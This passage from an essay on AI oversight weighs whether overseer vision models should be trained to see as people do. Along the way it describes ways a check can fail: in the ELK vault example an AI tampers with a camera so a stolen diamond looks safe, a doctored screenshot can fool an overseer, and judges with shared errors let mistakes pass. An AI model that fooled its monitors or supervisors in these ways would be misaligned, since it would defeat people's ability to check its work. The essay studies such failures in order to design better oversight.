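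A classifier trained to see as people do would still raise such false alarms, because people also see accidental shapes. The alarms might be more useful, though, since a symbol that many viewers notice in a brick wall can upset them even if it is accidental. A reviewer would then have to decide whether to treat an accidental symbol like a deliberate one.

### Pictures too faint for people

Most tests of hidden content leave out pictures that people can't recognize. Li and colleagues, for example, chose settings that kept the hidden content visible to people. This makes the comparison with models fair, but it makes people look more reliable than they would be on an unfiltered collection.

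People also miss some of the remaining pictures. In Pu and colleagues' picture-selection tests, people got 96% of the puzzles with hidden words completely right, but only 32% of the puzzles with hidden animals. The three models tested solved none of either kind.

Faint content is also hard for Adaptive View Retrieval. It made 58 errors on 1,170 test pictures: 41 misses and 17 false alarms on harmless digits. Most of the misses were hateful symbols, especially faint ones.

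A message that people can't see in a full-size picture may become visible when the picture is shrunk to a thumbnail, or when a caption tells them what to look for. A classifier trained to match what people see in the original would miss such a message, but one that examines several versions of the picture can check for it. If nobody can see a message at all, the first premise implies that it does little harm, and a classifier that copied human perception would be right to ignore it.

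## Whether human-aligned perception should be a training target

An overseer may have to confirm that a robot has fitted the right part, or that a screenshot matches an AI agent's account of its work. A mistake there can do harm even if nobody looks at the picture, so the argument for human-aligned perception needs a different starting point from the one for content classifiers. Roughly, it starts from the premise that an overseer should see what people would see because it acts for them. The other premises are that researchers can already measure how closely a model does this, that a model that sees as people do is harder to attack, and that the drawbacks of training one are acceptable.

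### Acting on people's behalf

There are two good reasons for an overseer model to notice everything that people notice. People delegate checks to it because they can't look at everything themselves, so they lose a protection if it overlooks something they would have noticed. They can also verify its reports more easily when the reports describe things they can see.

They are poor reasons for it to stop there. Someone who delegates a check wants to know what is happening, and how a scene looks is only evidence of that. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. People judge the system's plans by watching the video that a prediction model expects the camera to record. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or that tampers with the camera, could produce a video in which the diamond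 looks safe. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering internally, but people could not detect it by watching the video.

Christiano and colleagues consider training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the prediction model's internal state. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", translates the information in that state into an answer and reports that the diamond is gone. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

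An overseer trained to match human perception, including its errors, would be a human simulator for pictures. The vault is a thought experiment about systems that can outwit their supervisors, and most image checks today are far simpler. But the problem with labels already arises in practice, since someone who labels a doctored screenshot as genuine teaches the overseer to accept it.

A defender of human-like perception could reply that people should be given a better view, for instance with more cameras, so that what they see is closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might fool all the sensors. An overseer acting for people should therefore detect at least what they would, but its role doesn't justify limiting it to that.

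### Many measures of human-likeness

To train for human-likeness, developers need a score to aim at, but the available scores rank models differently. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures on 80 vision models from the Brain-Score ranking and found an average correlation between measures of 0.198. Some models ranked near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another. The two models at the top of the overall ranking came 71st and 75th on the measures based on brain recordings. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores also changed the overall order, and the new order had a correlation of 0.47 with the old one.

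Some disagreement is expected, since Brain-Score mixes recordings from primate visual areas with people's choices about pictures. Measures of behaviour agreed better with one another, especially when they used the same images. But people's odd-one-out choices, the kind of data behind AligNet, agreed more with recordings from the first visual area than with other measures of behaviour.

Newer models' rankings also differed from task to task in *More Accurate, Less Human*. In 37% of model pairs, the model that named more silhouettes correctly made errors that were less like people's. The paper recommends checking a model on the particular task before using it as a stand-in for human viewers.

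Developers can also raise some scores without giving a model any new ability. Blurring the input brings both shape bias and error consistency (κ) closer to human levels without changing the model's weights. Wolff and colleagues report a shape bias of 80% for an ordinary ResNet-101 with blurred input, close to the 78% that Jaini and colleagues got by retraining a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Blur may be a fair way to imitate someone who sees a picture for a fifth of a second, but an overseer that has to read small print needs the detail that blurring removes.

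One answer is to measure the specific ability the overseer needs, such as finding hidden words or following a wire, instead of general human-likeness. That would make the score much more meaningful. It would also change the training goal from human-likeness to accuracy, because a developer who trains a model to find hidden words would grade it against the words that are really there. Human perception would then only help to decide which tests matter.

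### Resistance to attack

Adversarial examples rely on changes that people can't see, so we might expect a model with more human-like vision to be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this relationship in 118 models, using 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They attacked each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and recorded how often it still classified ImageNet pictures correctly. The attacks could change each colour value by at most a quarter, a half or one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

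Average human-likeness only weakly predicted resistance to the attacks. A model's average score on the benchmarks based on brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance. Its average score on the behavioural benchmarks explained at most 7.1%, and the correlation was statistically significant only for the weakest attack. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with resistance to the two stronger attacks.

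The benchmarks that did predict resistance well all concerned texture or shape. They included responses to textures in two early visual areas and several scores from cue-conflict pictures. Models that chose the shape more often in those pictures tended to resist attacks better. These results are the study's best support for the security claim, but adversarial training is an obvious alternative explanation, because it raises both shape bias and resistance to attack. Several of the models had been trained this way, and Hoak and colleagues don't report the correlations without them. The attacks were also weak by the standards of adversarial training, which often allows changes of four steps.

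Training experiments are better evidence than correlations. The developmental schedule made networks more resistant to one standard attack, so at least one human-inspired method improves security to some extent. But training for robustness doesn't necessarily make perception human-like, because adversarially trained networks can resist small changes and still draw category boundaries where people don't. Human-like vision could even weaken security where an attacker hides instructions that only an AI agent can read.

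### When the person and the overseer miss the same things

Finally, the case for training models to perceive as people do depends on the drawbacks being acceptable. The main one is that an overseer that makes the same errors as people catches fewer of those errors.

Suppose a person and an overseer both check 1,000 images that should raise an alarm, and each misses 100. If their errors are independent, the overseer misses a tenth of the 100 images that the person missed, so 10 of the 1,000 (1%) get past both. If their errors overlap, more get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the misses, the share that both miss is

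$$M = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the misses, which equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a miss rate of $p$. When the two miss equally often, $\rho$ is the same as κ. If each misses 10% of the images, both standard deviations are 0.3, and a κ of 0.5 makes $M$ equal to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055. Both then miss 55 images, so the overseer catches only 45 of the person's 100 misses instead of 90.

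The table repeats the calculation with κ values from the benchmark of distorted pictures. Those pictures were much harder, so the rows indicate only the rough scale.

| κ | Comparable pair in the benchmark | Missed by both | Person's misses that the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.28 | Person and CLIP model | 3.5% | 65% |
| 0.37 | Person and the same model with blurred input | 4.3% | 57% |
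| 0.43 | Two people | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.50 | – | 5.5% | 45% |

By this argument, when a model improves on the human-likeness benchmark, its overseer becomes a worse second check. Wolff and colleagues consider the conflict fundamental because a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't.

The calculation compares overseers that miss equally often, but current models are much worse than people at some tasks, and this favours human-like training. Suppose an overseer misses 95% of hidden words, as many models from 2025 did, while a person misses 10%. Even if their errors are independent, 9.5% of the words get past both. If human-like training cut the overseer's miss rate to 10%, this would fall to 5.5% at a κ of 0.5, so the shared errors would be worth accepting. They would become a reason to avoid human-like training once another method offered the same accuracy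 without them.

The formula also assumes that the person and the overseer both examine every image. If the person sees only what the overseer flags, the overseer's accuracy matters more than the overlap.

### What happens when language models check each other

Direct evidence on how shared errors affect oversight comes from language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge whether other models' answers were correct. They measured the similarity between two models with an extension of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama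 model, though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Similar mistakes also limited what one model could learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

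Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler situation, in which two models judge the same true or false claims. They used 15 openly available models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal responses, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

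Accuracy made a bigger difference. When the researchers took verdicts from simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal responses instead of from the models' answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the classifiers were more accurate. In the example of the 1,000 images, cutting the overseer's miss rate from 10% to 5% while the correlation stays at 0.5 also lowers the share that both miss, from 5.5% to 3.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 without improving accuracy reduces it about as much, to 3.7%.

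Both studies compare models with other models, and neither uses images. They show that shared errors can weaken a check, but not how many errors a vision model trained to see like people would share with its supervisors.

### Three possible targets

"Seeing as people do" can mean at least three things for a developer who has to choose what to reward in training:

- Correct percepts: the model should match people wherever they are right.
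- Percepts and errors: the model should also be wrong where people are wrong, as a perfect κ would require.
- Separate reports: the model should find everything people see, and report anything they can't see separately.

The targets differ in the cases where people's eyes fail them.

| Target | Word that people can see | Text too faint for people | Equal lines that look unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
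| Correct percepts | Report it | No guidance | No guidance |
| Percepts and errors | Report it | Ignore it | Report a difference |
| Separate reports | Report it | Report it as invisible to people | Report equal lengths that look unequal |

Training for correct percepts may not require perfect labels, because models that learn from faulty labels don't always reproduce the faults. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested 13 image classifiers trained on labels from people who were right about 82% of the time. Most of the classifiers used methods designed for faulty labels. On new pictures, they were right 84.5% to 90.0% of the time, and their mistakes were more like one another's than like people's. The test used only ten categories of very small pictures, and some of the people's errors may have been careless. Training can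 average out careless errors because they differ from person to person, but it couldn't do the same for an illusion that fools nearly everyone, because nearly all the labels would give the same wrong answer.

Training a model to match human errors makes sense when its purpose is to predict people. Designers already use vision models to screen charts, and a model that misreads charts the way readers do can help them catch confusing ones. An overseer could use such a model to predict which images a human reviewer is likely to get wrong, and give those a second check. The model would only predict human errors, so another part of the system would still have to get the answer right.

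For oversight, it works best to have a model report separately how an image looks to people and what is actually there. VLMs can already give different answers about an illusion depending on which of these they are asked. Developers could check the first report against people's answers and the second against pictures whose contents they know, such as ones to which they have added text too faint for anyone to read. They would then know the right answer, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, nobody may be able to tell whether the diamond is safe.

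People can't confirm a report of something invisible to them just by looking, so the overseer would need to supply evidence, such as a higher-contrast copy of the image. But such processing can also bring out meaningless patterns. Training on artificial pictures might also fail to carry over to real ones, as happened with models trained to find one style of hidden text. No study has yet compared overseers trained for these three targets, so the preference for separate reports rests on argument rather than a direct test.

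### Whose perception counts

All three targets depend on what people see, but people can see different things in the same image, as they did with the pictures of fogged mirrors. A hateful symbol may mean nothing to most viewers but be unmistakable to the people it threatens. If a developer trains on the majority's answer, the model learns that the symbol isn't there. Recording what share of viewers notice something, and which viewers they are, would preserve the minority's answer.

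Viewing conditions matter as much as the choice of viewers. Wolff and colleagues point out that people who look for longer than the benchmark's 200 milliseconds move their eyes several times, so their responses involve reasoning as well as perception. More of their errors would then come from lapses of attention. An overseer model that stands in for a careful reviewer shouldn't be trained to match the errors of people who saw each image only briefly.

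In specialist work, untrained viewers are often the wrong standard. Medical models rely on colour and satellite models on texture, and both can be better evidence than shape. An expert's perception is a more sensible target, but experts also make mistakes. When a later test, such as a biopsy or a ground survey, can establish the truth, the model should be trained on that result even if no expert could have seen it in the image. Experts can still help explain the result and notice when the model has relied on an irrelevant detail.

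### Varied overseers

A developer could use several overseers that fail in different ways instead of making one overseer more human. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this idea with 17 openly available VLMs from eight families on questions about pictures. The correlation between their results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The 17 models were worth only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for any model, but joint failures on those questions are no less harmful.

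On one benchmark, a vote among models, weighted by their accuracy, got 86.7% of the questions right, hardly better than the best single model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each model family a single vote recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on these questions, but lowered accuracy on easier ones.

Voting missed many correct answers within the group. Always picking the best of the 17 answers would have scored 95.1%. An oversight system could instead send an image to a person whenever any one model flags it, which would catch more problems but also raise more false alarms.

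Asking opposite questions is another easy check. If two overseers both accept that the left line is longer and that the right line is longer, both have made an error. Gorbett and colleagues used this principle to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. The check can't detect a wrong answer that both overseers give consistently, which is how a shared illusion would appear.

### Referral to people

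Pairing a classifier with a person may produce more varied errors than pairing it with another model. Liu and colleagues paired a classifier that was right 85.0% of the time with a person who was right 81.9% of the time, and at least one of them was right on 95.8% of the pictures. When they paired the same classifier with a more accurate one (90.0%), the figure was only 92.3%. The person was less accurate than the second classifier but helped more because their errors overlapped less with the first classifier's.

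Those figures apply only if someone always knows which answer to trust. A simple rule, using the person's answer whenever the classifier had low confidence, raised accuracy from 85.0% to about 90%. Using the best other classifier's answer instead of the person's raised it to 87.3%. The rule works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. A model that confidently describes a landscape and misses the word hidden in it would never refer the picture to a person, so reviewers would also need to see a random sample of the images that were not referred.

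People don't automatically benefit from a model's advice either. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had examined which factors affect combinations of human and machine image classifiers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what happens when the person doesn't know how good the model is. In their mathematical model, a person who makes a numerical estimate can be sure of gaining from the AI's advice only if

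$$\gamma < \delta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

$\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is the person's own judgment, so the fraction is the share of variation in that judgment that is error. $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between the person's and the AI's errors that the person considers possible, and $\delta$ is the weakest relationship between the AI's output and the truth that they consider possible. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive $\delta$ is enough. If they tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be better or the person worse before relying on the AI is safe.

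Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models overlapped in data from forecasting and social science. Prompting the model to consider what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. These tasks weren't visual, but the condition gives a reason not to train for human errors, because such training raises $\gamma$ by design. The condition also suggests a way to make referral more useful without changing the model, which is to test the overseer on images with known contents. A person who knows how the overseer performs can benefit from any new information it provides, even if some errors overlap.
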